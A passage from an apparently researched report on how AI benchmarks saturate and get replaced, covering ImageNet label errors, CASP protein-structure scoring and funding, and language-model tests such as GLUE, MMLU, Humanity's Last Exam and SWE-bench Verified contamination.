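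These estimates are based on different photographs and probably on different definitions of an error. Some mistakes are also very hard to see. Volkov and colleagues found that a snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper was really a sidewinder, a species that looks nearly identical. They confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The organisers' check of 1,500 labels could easily have missed errors like that.

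Wrong labels matter less if they lower every model's score equally. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the errors left the ranking of models unchanged. Volkov and colleagues, however, report that their own earlier, partial relabelling did change rankings, and their new results suggest why. Under the new labels, models trained in the ordinary way on labelled images gained at most 1.2 points in accuracy, while multimodal language models, which handle both images and text, gained 5 to 6. Some gain was expected because the new scoring accepts any correct label for a photograph with several objects, but that does not easily explain the difference between the two groups. A model trained on ImageNet's labels can learn their quirks, while one that learned about snakes from other data is marked wrong when it correctly names a snake that ImageNet mislabels.

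The rankings therefore seem reliable enough for comparing models of the same kind, but much less reliable for comparing different kinds. This is a problem for early warning, because the test should detect new kinds of model.

### Many successors and no replacement

Several new tests targeted particular weaknesses. Most ImageNet photographs of chairs show them upright and facing the camera. For ObjectNet, researchers from MIT and IBM paid crowdworkers to take new photographs of objects in odd positions and from odd angles. Leading models performed noticeably worse on these photographs, according to the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (2019), in *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models*. A year later, IBM (2020) announced a contest based on the data. WebVision, launched in 2017, kept ImageNet's 1,000 categories but used 2.4 million web images for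 training that nobody had labelled by hand. Other tests used sketches, artworks or deliberately difficult photographs. For models that combine images with text, Li and Deng promoted Visual Genome, which has 1.8 million questions and answers about some 108,000 pictures.

Researchers also reused ImageNet by fixing the target score and measuring the time or money needed to reach it. In DAWNBench, a Stanford project, teams competed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet as fast or as cheaply as possible. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (Howard, 2018) describes one such effort. This kind of contest does not saturate in the same way, because teams can usually still save some time or money. But it measures efficiency and would not have alerted anyone to new capabilities.

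None of these tests became the single benchmark that everyone followed. Each isolated one weakness, and many borrowed ImageNet's categories. Volkov and colleagues show that those tests inherited ImageNet's mistakes as a result. In 2026, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition.

Researchers now usually get that number by scoring their own models on the 50,000 validation photographs, whose labels have been public since the contest. During the contest, someone outside the team held the answers, but only good practice now prevents a team from picking whichever version of its model does best on those photographs. This may be good enough for a routine check that a new design works at all. The thesis *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) uses ImageNet for its large-scale experiments, and researchers who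 propose new vision designs nearly always report a result on it.

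## CASP and its change of questions

ImageNet's organisers closed their contest as scores neared the top. CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) originally tested whether a computer could work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. It reached a similar point in 2020, but its organisers kept it running and changed the questions.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists want to know it to understand diseases and design drugs. Finding the shape by experiment can take years.

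### Predicting structures nobody has published

CASP depends on laboratories that are about to solve a protein's structure by experiment. They send the organisers the protein's sequence and keep the structure out of papers, talks and databases until the predictions are in. The organisers post the sequence, and anyone may enter. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, the deadline is now usually 72 hours for automatic servers and two weeks for teams that use human judgment. A team can normally submit up to five predicted structures per target.

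Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structure. For the latest round, CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the part they judge and tells entrants not to contact them directly. The organisers publish all the predictions and scores.

The 2024 round, CASP16, had 101 targets from 56 experimental groups in 15 countries, and 110 research groups made more than 128,000 submissions, according to the organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026). Most CASP targets are harder to predict than the average newly solved structure, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*.

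### How assessors score a shape

The main score for single proteins is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". Assessors lay the prediction over the experimental structure and measure how far each residue (each amino acid in the chain) lies from its true position, using one carbon atom per residue as the marker. They record the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and take the mean:

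GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are typically about 1.5 ångströms apart. If a prediction places 60% of residues within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, its score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100)/4 = 83.75.

CASP adopted this measure in its third round. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* explains its advantage over the older root-mean-square deviation, which squares every error before averaging and so lets a few large errors dominate. Suppose one prediction places 90% of a protein chain exactly right and the last 10% 30 ångströms out of place, while another places every residue 9.5 ångströms out of place. Both have a root-mean-square deviation of about 9.5 ångströms, but the first scores 90 on GDT_TS and the second scores 0. A GDT_TS score around 20 means a largely random prediction.

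*Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes a stricter version, GDT_HA, which uses cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If the prediction in the worked example had 30% of its residues within 0.5 ångströms, it would score 66.25 on this version instead of 83.75. Tighter cutoffs leave more room for scores to rise, but only while the experimental structures are precise enough to check predictions against.

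### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

According to Chen, scores before 2020 generally ranged from the 30s to the 50s. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, entered CASP13 in 2018 with its program AlphaFold and won by a large margin. AlphaFold's median score was 59 in the hardest category, for proteins with no detectable relative of known structure to copy from.

DeepMind then redesigned the program. The new version, AlphaFold2, learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures. It also used evolutionary evidence from related proteins in many species. Residues that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together, so comparing these proteins gives clues about which residues are close to each other.

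At CASP14 in 2020, about two-thirds of AlphaFold2's predictions scored above 90, according to CASP's press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020). That figure covers all targets, so comparing it directly with the 59 of 2018 overstates the jump, though the jump was still very large. CASP also ranks groups by how far they stand above the average entrant. On that measure, AlphaFold2 scored two to three times as high as the next groups, many of which had also improved a lot.

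The CASP13 results in 2018 clearly signaled that further progress was coming, but not how soon. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who followed the contest closely, had expected it to take ten years to get from those results to the 2020 ones, according to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020). It took two. Because CASP rounds are two years apart, anyone relying on CASP alone would have had no measure of progress in between.

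### What "solved" meant

John Moult, CASP's co-founder, said that "in some sense the problem is solved" in a Nature report that Scientific American ran as *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. He meant that, for many single proteins, predictions had become about as good as experiments. Above a score of roughly 90, the remaining differences between the two are about as large as those caused by experimental error or the protein's own movement. AlQuraishi called the structures "fundamentally floppy" and said it made little sense to ask for much more precision.

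The practical ceiling of the test is therefore below 100, and nobody knows exactly where it lies for a given protein. ImageNet's labels caused the same problem. In CASP, though, the best predictions have become good enough to help correct the experimental structures they are scored against. In CASP16, an assessor used them to suggest possible improvements to three of these structures.

About a third of AlphaFold2's predictions in 2020 scored 90 or below, though most of those were still good. The bigger limitation was that the targets were single proteins or parts of them. Many proteins work in groups, switch between shapes or bind to other molecules, and in 2026 Moult still described "a whole string of these problems" as not fully solved.

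Moult was speaking to Scientific American for *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, which reported in August 2026 that Google DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team. He found the decision unsurprising. In his account, DeepMind had picked protein structure because it could tell clearly whether it had succeeded, and it had. That success gave the laboratory a reason to leave the problem. Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group helped lay the groundwork for AlphaFold, said she would also have dissolved the team.

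### Why fresh targets did not keep the test hard

AlphaFold2 could not have memorised the answers to CASP14, because they were not public when it made its predictions. That is why the result persuaded biologists so quickly. But new targets only prevent contamination. New proteins of the same kind are about as difficult as the old ones, so a system that has learned how proteins fold will get them right too. Their experimental structures also have about the same measurement error, so the highest meaningful score does not change. Rolling question sets for language models have the same limitation.

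Using unpublished structures does not fully prevent contamination, because one of them can closely resemble a structure already in the Protein Data Bank. A program may then do well by adapting the known structure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues raise this problem for several of the newer categories, where it makes a good score hard to interpret.

To make room for measurable improvement again, CASP's organisers have used harder proteins and asked different questions. They had scored complexes, groups of proteins joined together, as a separate category since 2014, and in 2022 CASP15 added trial categories for RNA, small molecules bound to proteins, and molecules that take several shapes. Nature's *After AlphaFold* described that round as still in AlphaFold's "long shadow", and most successful entries since then have used some version of the program.

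### Several kinds of plateau

In their overview of CASP16, Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that "things seem to have stalled". The causes differ by category, and only the stall for single proteins is clearly saturation in the strict sense.

For single proteins, the median score of the best prediction per target passed 90 in 2020, rose slightly in 2022 and hardly moved in 2024, although DeepMind had released AlphaFold3 in the meantime. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that entrants missed no target's overall fold. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, likewise see barely any room for improvement in the position of the main chain. The bottom of the range is still improving, as fewer predictions go badly wrong. The main remaining difficulty is size. Of 21 structures or parts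 of structures where even the best prediction scored below 90, only three came from targets with fewer than 500 residues.

The best single entrant in this category was an automatic server, which did slightly better than AlphaFold3, mostly by making fewer bad predictions. For much of CASP's history, teams with human input had beaten the servers.

#### Complexes

For complexes, assessors check which residues touch across the boundary between two proteins. Precision is the share of predicted contacts that are real, recall is the share of real contacts that the prediction includes, and the score combines them:

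F₁ = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

The best predictions in CASP16 had a median score of about 0.80, which is what a prediction with 90% precision and 72% recall would get. Scores rose sharply in 2022, when entrants first applied AlphaFold's methods to complexes successfully, and by less in 2024, when part of the gain may have come from easier targets. Nobody has measured the highest score that experimental error allows, so it is hard to tell saturation from stagnation, but the organisers think there is room for improvement.

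In earlier rounds, entrants received the stoichiometry of each complex (how many copies of each protein it contained), which made their task easier than a working biologist's. CASP16 at first withheld this information, but for about 70% of the targets, many groups worked it out anyway, usually from related complexes.

Complexes of an antibody and the molecule it attacks are much harder to predict. The two molecules usually haven't evolved together for long, so they lack the matching mutations that AlphaFold uses as clues. In CASP16 one group did impressively by combining AlphaFold with an older, physics-based method of fitting molecules together, but it still scored poorly on three of the eight targets. These errors matter in practice because many drugs are antibodies.

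#### RNA

RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, also folds into shapes. CASP16 had 42 RNA targets, and almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was available as a template. Programs based on deep learning did no better than traditional ones. They usually predicted the standard pairings between the chain's building blocks but missed the unusual ones. For one typical target, even the closest prediction contained none of the six unusual pairs in the experimental structure.

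RNA prediction has stagnated rather than saturated, most likely because there are too few examples. The Protein Data Bank has more than 200,000 structures, but only 116 of those it released in 2024 consisted of RNA alone.

#### Small molecules

Most drugs are ligands, small molecules that attach to a protein. For CASP16, two pharmaceutical companies supplied data on 228 protein–ligand complexes. The organisers ran AlphaFold3 for comparison, and it placed the ligands more accurately than any entrant, with a median error of just over 1 ångström.

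Computational researchers usually count a prediction within 2.5 ångströms as a success, and by that standard AlphaFold3 did well. But Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist deciding which compound to make next would want predictions within 1 ångström, and only about half of AlphaFold3's were that close. The test was also fairly easy, because the proteins were well-known drug targets and the archive already held fragments of many of the compounds.

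Predicting how tightly a ligand binds went much worse. Assessors compared the predicted order of binding strengths with the measured order using Kendall's τ, a statistic that is 1 for a perfect order and averages 0 for guessing. The predictions scored only 0.42, which means about 71% of pairs were in the right order. Giving entrants the true structures did not help, so inaccurate structures were not the cause of the errors.

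#### Shapes that change, and knowing when to trust a prediction

Many proteins move between several shapes, and some have no fixed shape. Of ten CASP16 targets with more than one distinct shape, assessors counted five as partial successes, and entrants accurately predicted a previously unknown shape in only one case. Assessors can also mark a correct prediction wrong, because it may match a real shape that the experiment did not capture.

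CASP also tests whether programs can estimate their own accuracy, which a biologist needs to know before relying on a prediction. In CASP16, one group supplied about 8,040 predictions for many of the targets, and entrants had to pick out the most accurate. For single proteins, choosing by AlphaFold2's confidence ratings typically gave a prediction within about 0.02 of the best available, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The best outside methods came within about 0.05. For the boundaries between proteins, no single group came close to picking the best prediction consistently.

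### CASP17

The organisers built the 2026 round around these failures. They asked for antibody complexes, new kinds of ligand, RNA and DNA without known relatives, molecules with several shapes, and proteins that are very large or have few known relatives. They stopped collecting ratings of single-protein predictions from outside methods, and began asking entrants to rate their own predictions of RNA, DNA and ligands. In its call for targets, CASP told laboratories that a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold3 can predict it well.

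This rule restores headroom but makes scores harder to compare between years. A median score of 70 in 2026 would not mean that the field had got worse since medians were in the 90s, because the organisers selected the targets for difficulty. They partly make up for this by reusing earlier scoring criteria where they can. Running an old program on the new targets, as they did in CASP16, also provides a baseline. But AlphaFold3 is an awkward baseline for CASP17. If a target is included because AlphaFold3 fails on it, another program of equal overall ability will probably do better on that target because the two programs make different mistakes.

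Registration opened on 31 March 2026, the first targets came out in the week of 27 April, and the prediction season had ended by 11 September. Partway through the season, CASP (2026) counted 269 registered groups and nearly 26,000 submissions. CASP originally had only protein targets, but by then the organisers had released 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets. They first released each protein target without its stoichiometry, then released the complexes again with it, so that assessors could see how much the extra information helped.

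The results came out around the start of the closing conference in Rome on 30 November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report by Mao and Yang (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists several first places for a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, including in single proteins, stoichiometry and antibody-type complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best result. CASP16 had suggested that this could work, since at least one group had an accurate answer for almost every ligand target, while most individual methods failed often.

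These first places do not show whether CASP17 produced the breakthroughs its organisers wanted, because some team would have come first in antibody complexes even if every prediction had been poor. Finding out requires comparing the teams' scores with those of older programs on the same targets.

### Who pays for the referee

CASP is cheap by the standards of AI research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave it $638,990 in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the record for the grant, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. The grant ran from 2012 to 31 May 2025. Science and the health news site STAT reported that CASP faced closure after the funding lapsed, and that Google DeepMind gave it a one-time gift.

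It is less clear who has funded the contest since. CASP's website still lists the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, the NIH institute that awarded the expired grant, as its sponsor. That listing may be out of date, so it is weak evidence that NIH has resumed its support.

A past winner had thus helped fund CASP, but the contest's design makes it hard for a sponsor to buy a better score. The experimental structures used as answers come from dozens of laboratories, entrants submit their predictions before those structures are public, and the assessors work at universities and research institutes in several countries. Anyone can check the published predictions against the structures once those are released.

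Blind targets do not prevent bias in which categories the organisers choose to run. A sponsor might prefer those in which its own program does well. John Jumper, who co-created AlphaFold2, is on CASP's scientific advisory board but is not an assessor. CASP lists him under Google DeepMind, though he announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. CASP17's categories also show little sign of favouritism, since the organisers looked for structures that AlphaFold3 gets wrong.

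Dependence on a sponsor is a more serious risk than rigged scores. Organisers who need another gift may hesitate to drop a category the sponsor likes or to publish a blunt assessment of the sponsor's program. Google DeepMind still has a commercial interest in protein structure through Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company it launched. But with the AlphaFold team gone, it has less reason to want a protein structure contest that continues for years, and a one-time gift does not pay for CASP18.

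## Language-model tests and how they are replaced

CASP gets its questions from laboratories that were going to work out the protein structures anyway. People who test language models have to write their questions or collect them from elsewhere. Since 2018, models have saturated one well-known set after another, and researchers have usually responded with a harder test. But OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, a programming test it had put together, because many of the remaining problems were faulty and models had seen some of the answers.

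### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing sets of English exercises into one average score. In one set, a system judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another, whether one statement follows from another. By July 2019 the best system averaged 88.4, ahead of the 87.1 that non-experts scored. Models still did badly on a separate diagnostic set, which included deciding whether "I have never seen a hummingbird" follows from "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" (it does not). *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that models scored 0.42 on the diagnostic set and people scored 0.80, on a scale where guessing earns 0.

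SuperGLUE replaced GLUE. Its makers kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and chose six more from about 30 proposals, rejecting tasks that untrained people found too hard or that BERT, a Google language model from 2018, found too easy. In a typical item, a system reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass. A version of BERT with extra training scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8, a gap the makers expected to be hard to close. Models closed it in little more than a year, as Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) noted in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which introduced the next test, MMLU.

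MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Students collected them from free online sources such as practice exams. In one of the easier questions, the test-taker has to count the numbers in the list 25, 26, …, 100. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, got 43.9% of the questions right, which was better than the crowd workers who tried the test but less than half the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts. They based this estimate on the 95th percentile of real exam takers where they had such data, and on educated guesses where they didn't.

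By January 2025 the leading models exceeded 90%. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded with *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. One question is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The exam has no overall human baseline, and it is hard to see who could provide one, since nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects.

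| Test | Released | First model scores | Human baseline | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 66.5 | 87.1 (non-experts) | 88.4 (July 2019) |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 (estimate) | about human level (by September 2020) |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% (GPT-3) | 34.5% (crowd workers), 89.8% (experts, estimate) | over 90% (by January 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 2.7% to 13.4% | none | 54.8% (November 2026) |

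The last figure comes from Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. As of late November 2026, only one model on this leaderboard had. It led the runner-up by eight points, well outside the margin of error, so the exam could still be used to identify a best model. The next three models scored between 46.1% and 46.5%, too close to rank.

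Newer language-model tests have not always been saturated faster than older ones. Models took at most 16 months to match people on SuperGLUE and up to 52 months to pass 90% on the later MMLU. But people have repeatedly been surprised by how fast scores rise once they start rising. Dan Hendrycks worked on both MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, which Scale AI co-created. In a Scale AI announcement about the exam, he recalled that the best model scored under 10% on MATH, his competition mathematics test, in 2021. Three years later, scores were above 90%, which few had predicted.

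GPQA (2023) consists of graduate-level questions designed so that a web search doesn't give away the answer. Scale Labs now lists it with MMLU among tests on which the best models match or exceed people. ARC-AGI (2019) is a set of visual puzzles. A system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Phan and colleagues cite the ARC contest as a case where models' scores rose from near zero to near perfect in a short time, but Akhtar and colleagues found that ARC-AGI still distinguished the best models in their study from one another.

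### How SWE-bench Verified ended

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. A system receives a user's report of a fault and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a fix. Automatic tests, which the system can't see, check that the fault is gone and that nothing else broke. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older collection and removed those that seemed unclear or unfair.

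OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. It took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

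Most of the flaws were tests that rejected correct work. In one problem, the automatic tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the fault report, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another problem, the report described one fault, but the tests covered three.

The 59.4% is a share of the hard problems left over, not of the whole test. It equals 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%. If all 82 were impossible, a system that had never seen the answers could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the record of 80.9%.

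Some systems had been trained on the answers, though. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the fault report never mentions, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to probe one model from each of three companies for knowledge of the test. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact fix for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

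OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful progress in programming, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The probe shows that models had seen some of the problems, and OpenAI found signs that exposure made success more likely, but it did not measure how much of the six-point rise came from exposure. There is still a good case for dropping the test. Scores were already close to the ceiling, and models could exceed it by reproducing memorized solutions, so nobody could tell what a score of 85% would mean.

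OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a newer test of the same kind, where its probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

### Writing harder questions

The most direct way to replace a saturated test is to write questions that current models can't answer. For Humanity's Last Exam, contributors tried their questions on several leading models, and only questions the models failed went to human reviewers. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 got through this filter, and 2,500 questions passed review and later checks. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, an average of $200 per question in the final set, not counting the reviewers' time.

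The first scores are misleading because models scored close to zero partly as a result of the filter, which selected questions that models got wrong. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The models used as filters also start at a disadvantage, as AlphaFold3 does in CASP17.

A new test also has a new scale, and no formula converts 90% on MMLU into a score on Humanity's Last Exam. The questions that are easiest to grade may not be the ones that matter. The exam's rules exclude open-ended questions and anything related to weapons of mass destruction, so a rising score provides little direct evidence of whether a model could help someone build such a weapon.

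Organisers can also make a test harder by tightening the scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) uses easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% of these right on a single attempt. The paper also groups the prompts in families of four and gives credit only for consistent success across repeated attempts and close variants. The same five models averaged 85.8% under that rule. The stricter rule is cheaper than hiring a thousand specialists, and it measures consistency, which users care about. But the repeated attempts take extra computing time, and the result can't be compared with the single-attempt scores on most leaderboards.

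### Removing questions

Organisers remove two kinds of question, and the effects are quite different.

Removing faulty questions raises the highest achievable score and often takes little effort. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, reports that 12 of the 70 official solutions to NaturalCodeBench, a programming test, failed the benchmark's own checks, so the researchers dropped those problems. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam paid outsiders to report errors. They also compared models with and without web search, and manually checked any question that a model got right only with search.

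Removing easy questions mostly changes how the results look. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, uses a set of 70 research-level physics problems called CritPt. Seven leading models had solved 30 of these in all five attempts, so the firm now counts only the other 40. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on those and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%, a gap of 11 points. If both models also solved the 30 easy problems, they would score about 84% and 78% on all 70, a gap of 6 points.

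The two models differ by between four and five solved problems on either test. The shorter test widens the gap in percentage points, but the random error grows by the same factor, so it is no better at telling the models apart. It is cheaper to run, and the firm can spend the savings on more attempts or new problems. But readers can no longer compare new scores with older ones, and someone who sees 72% where there used to be 84% may think the model got worse.

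### Hiding the questions

Hiding a test protects it from contamination. As an earlier section explained, there is no good evidence that it slows saturation.

GLUE's organisers kept the answers to several of their test sets private. Researchers ran their systems on the questions and uploaded the results to a website, which returned a score. For SuperGLUE, the organisers also limited each user to two uploads a day and six a month, to keep people from tuning their systems to the hidden answers by trial and error. Outsiders could still read the questions and judge whether they were sensible.

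Some newer tests hide the questions too, which makes errors much harder to find. An outside programmer can see that a check in SWE-bench Verified depends on an arbitrary function name. If a private test has the same defect, only its owner can find it, and may not be eager to look. The error reports on Humanity's Last Exam also depended on outsiders being able to read the questions.

The exam has a second, hidden set of questions for detecting models that have learned the public ones. A much lower score on the hidden set would be a sign of contamination. But Scale Labs does not report scores on that set, so readers of the leaderboard cannot make this comparison.

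Some organisers publish a sample of their questions and keep the rest private. Kelly and colleagues released about a fifth of their prompts. Artificial Analysis published part of AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, after adjusting the selection so that models score about the same on the public and private parts. Readers can use a sample to judge what kind of questions a test contains, but not to check the hidden ones for errors.

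### Adding questions on a schedule

A hidden test can leak without its owner noticing, but an early leak matters less if new questions replace the old ones. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) describe a test of about 1,000 questions built partly from recent competitions, news articles and scientific abstracts. They planned to replace a sixth of the questions every month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, and to keep the new ones private for a month before publishing them.

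At that rate, all the questions are replaced in about six months. Tests from January and July would then share no questions, so their scores are comparable only if the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones. White and colleagues instead wanted the best models to get roughly 30% to 70% right on each task, which means making the questions harder as models improve. LiveBench's coverage has also changed. It started with 18 tasks in six categories, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, counts 21 datasets in seven.

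The benchmark also needs continual upkeep. To keep the leaderboard consistent, the organisers have to run every listed model on each batch of new questions, so they planned to list no more than about 50 models. Updates soon fell behind schedule. LiveBench came out in June 2024, and a version of the paper that ranks models from late November describes only two completed updates.

LiveCodeBench uses dates in another way. Its organisers collect problems from programming contests and record when each one appeared, so anyone can limit a model's test to problems published after its training data ends. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) says the collection "will keep on updating". But *USA*, from September 2026, still uses the sixth release, whose newest problems are from April 2025. A model trained on data from 2026 could have seen all of them, as with any ordinary public test.

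As with CASP's fresh targets, even a punctual schedule does not restore headroom by itself. LiveBench's top scores were tightly bunched despite its updates.

### A worked case: Intelligence Index v5

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one score, which it calls the Intelligence Index. Version 4 appeared in January 2026 and version 5 on 27 October. The revision used all four methods. It added two tests, changed three existing ones and dropped three: GDPval-AA (professional work), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents). The table combines the announcement with the firm's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

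| Test | What a system does | Weight | Private | Change | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | office assignments that end in finished files | 15% | yes | kept | 1812 (a relative rating) |
| AutomationBench-AA | automates steps in business software | 5% | yes | kept | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | answers questions from long documents | 5% | no | kept | 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes real software projects | 15% | yes | new | 46% |
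| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | completes tasks on a command line | 10% | no | kept | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | carries out scientific analyses | 15% | no | new | 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | solves research-level physics problems | 10% | yes | cut to 40 problems | 72% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | recalls facts or admits ignorance | 15% | yes | cleaned and extended | 48 (on its own scale) |
| HLE-Diamond | answers expert questions | 10% | no | replaces Humanity's Last Exam | 68% |

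The private rows add up to 60% of the index. This is the first version in which most of the weight comes from private tests or hidden answers.

HLE-Diamond is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 78% on the reasoning half and 58% on the knowledge half. The exam's makers also maintain HLE-Rolling, a version they update by correcting errors. They have also replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones from the hidden set. These swaps use up the hidden set, since a question can't be hidden again once it is released.

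On the new index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57. The best open-weights model, meaning one whose files anyone can download and run, was 12 points behind the leader. On the previous version, the gap had been 3 points. (The model in question, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not actually been released yet. The best that people could already download were 26 points behind.)

The gap between open models and the leaders grew from 3 points on the old index to 12 on the new one, probably more because the tests changed than because open models suddenly fell far behind. The new tests evidently spread scores out more, which explains part of the increase. The difference between the same model at low and at maximum effort is 20 points instead of 10 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 29 instead of 20 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But stretching by that much would widen a 3-point gap to only about 4 to 6 points. Most of the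 rest probably comes from what the new selection of tests covers.

Contamination doesn't explain the rest well. If open models had learned the old public tests, they would be expected to trail most on private ones. But the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond (31 points) and Terminal-Bench-Science (29 points), neither of which is private. On FrontierCode, which is private, the best open model trailed by 18 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro even had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Whether open models are 3 or 12 points behind depends heavily on which abilities the index includes and how much weight each one gets.

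### What researchers lose when tests keep changing

Frequent replacement makes it harder for a field to coordinate. The developer reports that Akhtar and colleagues reviewed include 190 benchmarks between them, so many pairs of models have few scores in common. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it could only recommend that other developers do the same. If only some do, readers can no longer compare all the developers' models on one programming score.

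The same benchmark name can refer to different versions of a test. "Humanity's Last Exam" can mean the preview version from before April 2025, the final 2,500 questions, HLE-Rolling or HLE-Diamond, and some early scores cover only the questions without images. In autumn 2026 the best score was 54.8% on Scale Labs' leaderboard and 68% on HLE-Diamond, so a regulator who had set an alert at 60% would have needed to specify which version counted.

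Organisers can preserve some comparability between the old and new versions of a test by running the same models on both. Artificial Analysis did this for AA-Omniscience and found that scores on the new version were about 2 points lower on average, which is small enough for rough comparisons. This works only if the old models are still available and the organiser can afford to run them. The ten best models on the new index cost between $0.96 and $13.04 per task at their maximum settings. The firm also launched a separate Progress Index to track models over time (covered in a later section).

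The field is probably still better off with a changing collection of tests than with one famous test, because everyone has a reason to optimise for a famous test and people read too much into it. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how GLUE, a set of nine English tasks, became a general marker of progress in language processing. The winner on a single test can also be arbitrary. Six different models each lead at least one of the nine tests in the new index, so which of them looked best would have depended on the choice of test.

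A collection of tests also limits the reward for gaming any one of them. If a developer tunes a model to gain 20 points on HLE-Diamond, the index rises by only 2, because the test has a weight of 10%. The next revision may also remove the test. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates, with rules for revision and retirement that organisers set in advance.

This argument works best when someone outside the laboratories chooses the tests and runs every model on all of them, as Artificial Analysis does. It doesn't justify letting each developer pick its own tests, since a developer can then leave out those its model does badly on. Even when an outsider chooses and runs the tests, a collection is better suited to comparing current models than to early warning. A real 20-point jump in one dangerous ability would also move an index like this by only about 2 points, so anyone watching only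 the headline number could easily miss it.

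## From contests for people to unsolved problems and paid work

A test hard enough for the best models is expensive to write and may be useful for only a year or two. Contests for people supply new problems every year, free of charge. Organisers keep the problems secret until the contest, and the contestants' results provide a human baseline under exam conditions. AI developers have therefore tried their models on mathematics, programming and hacking contests, and by 2026 the models were at or near the top of all three. Evaluators have since turned to mathematics problems with no published solution and to jobs that someone previously paid a person to do.

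### Olympiads and programming finals

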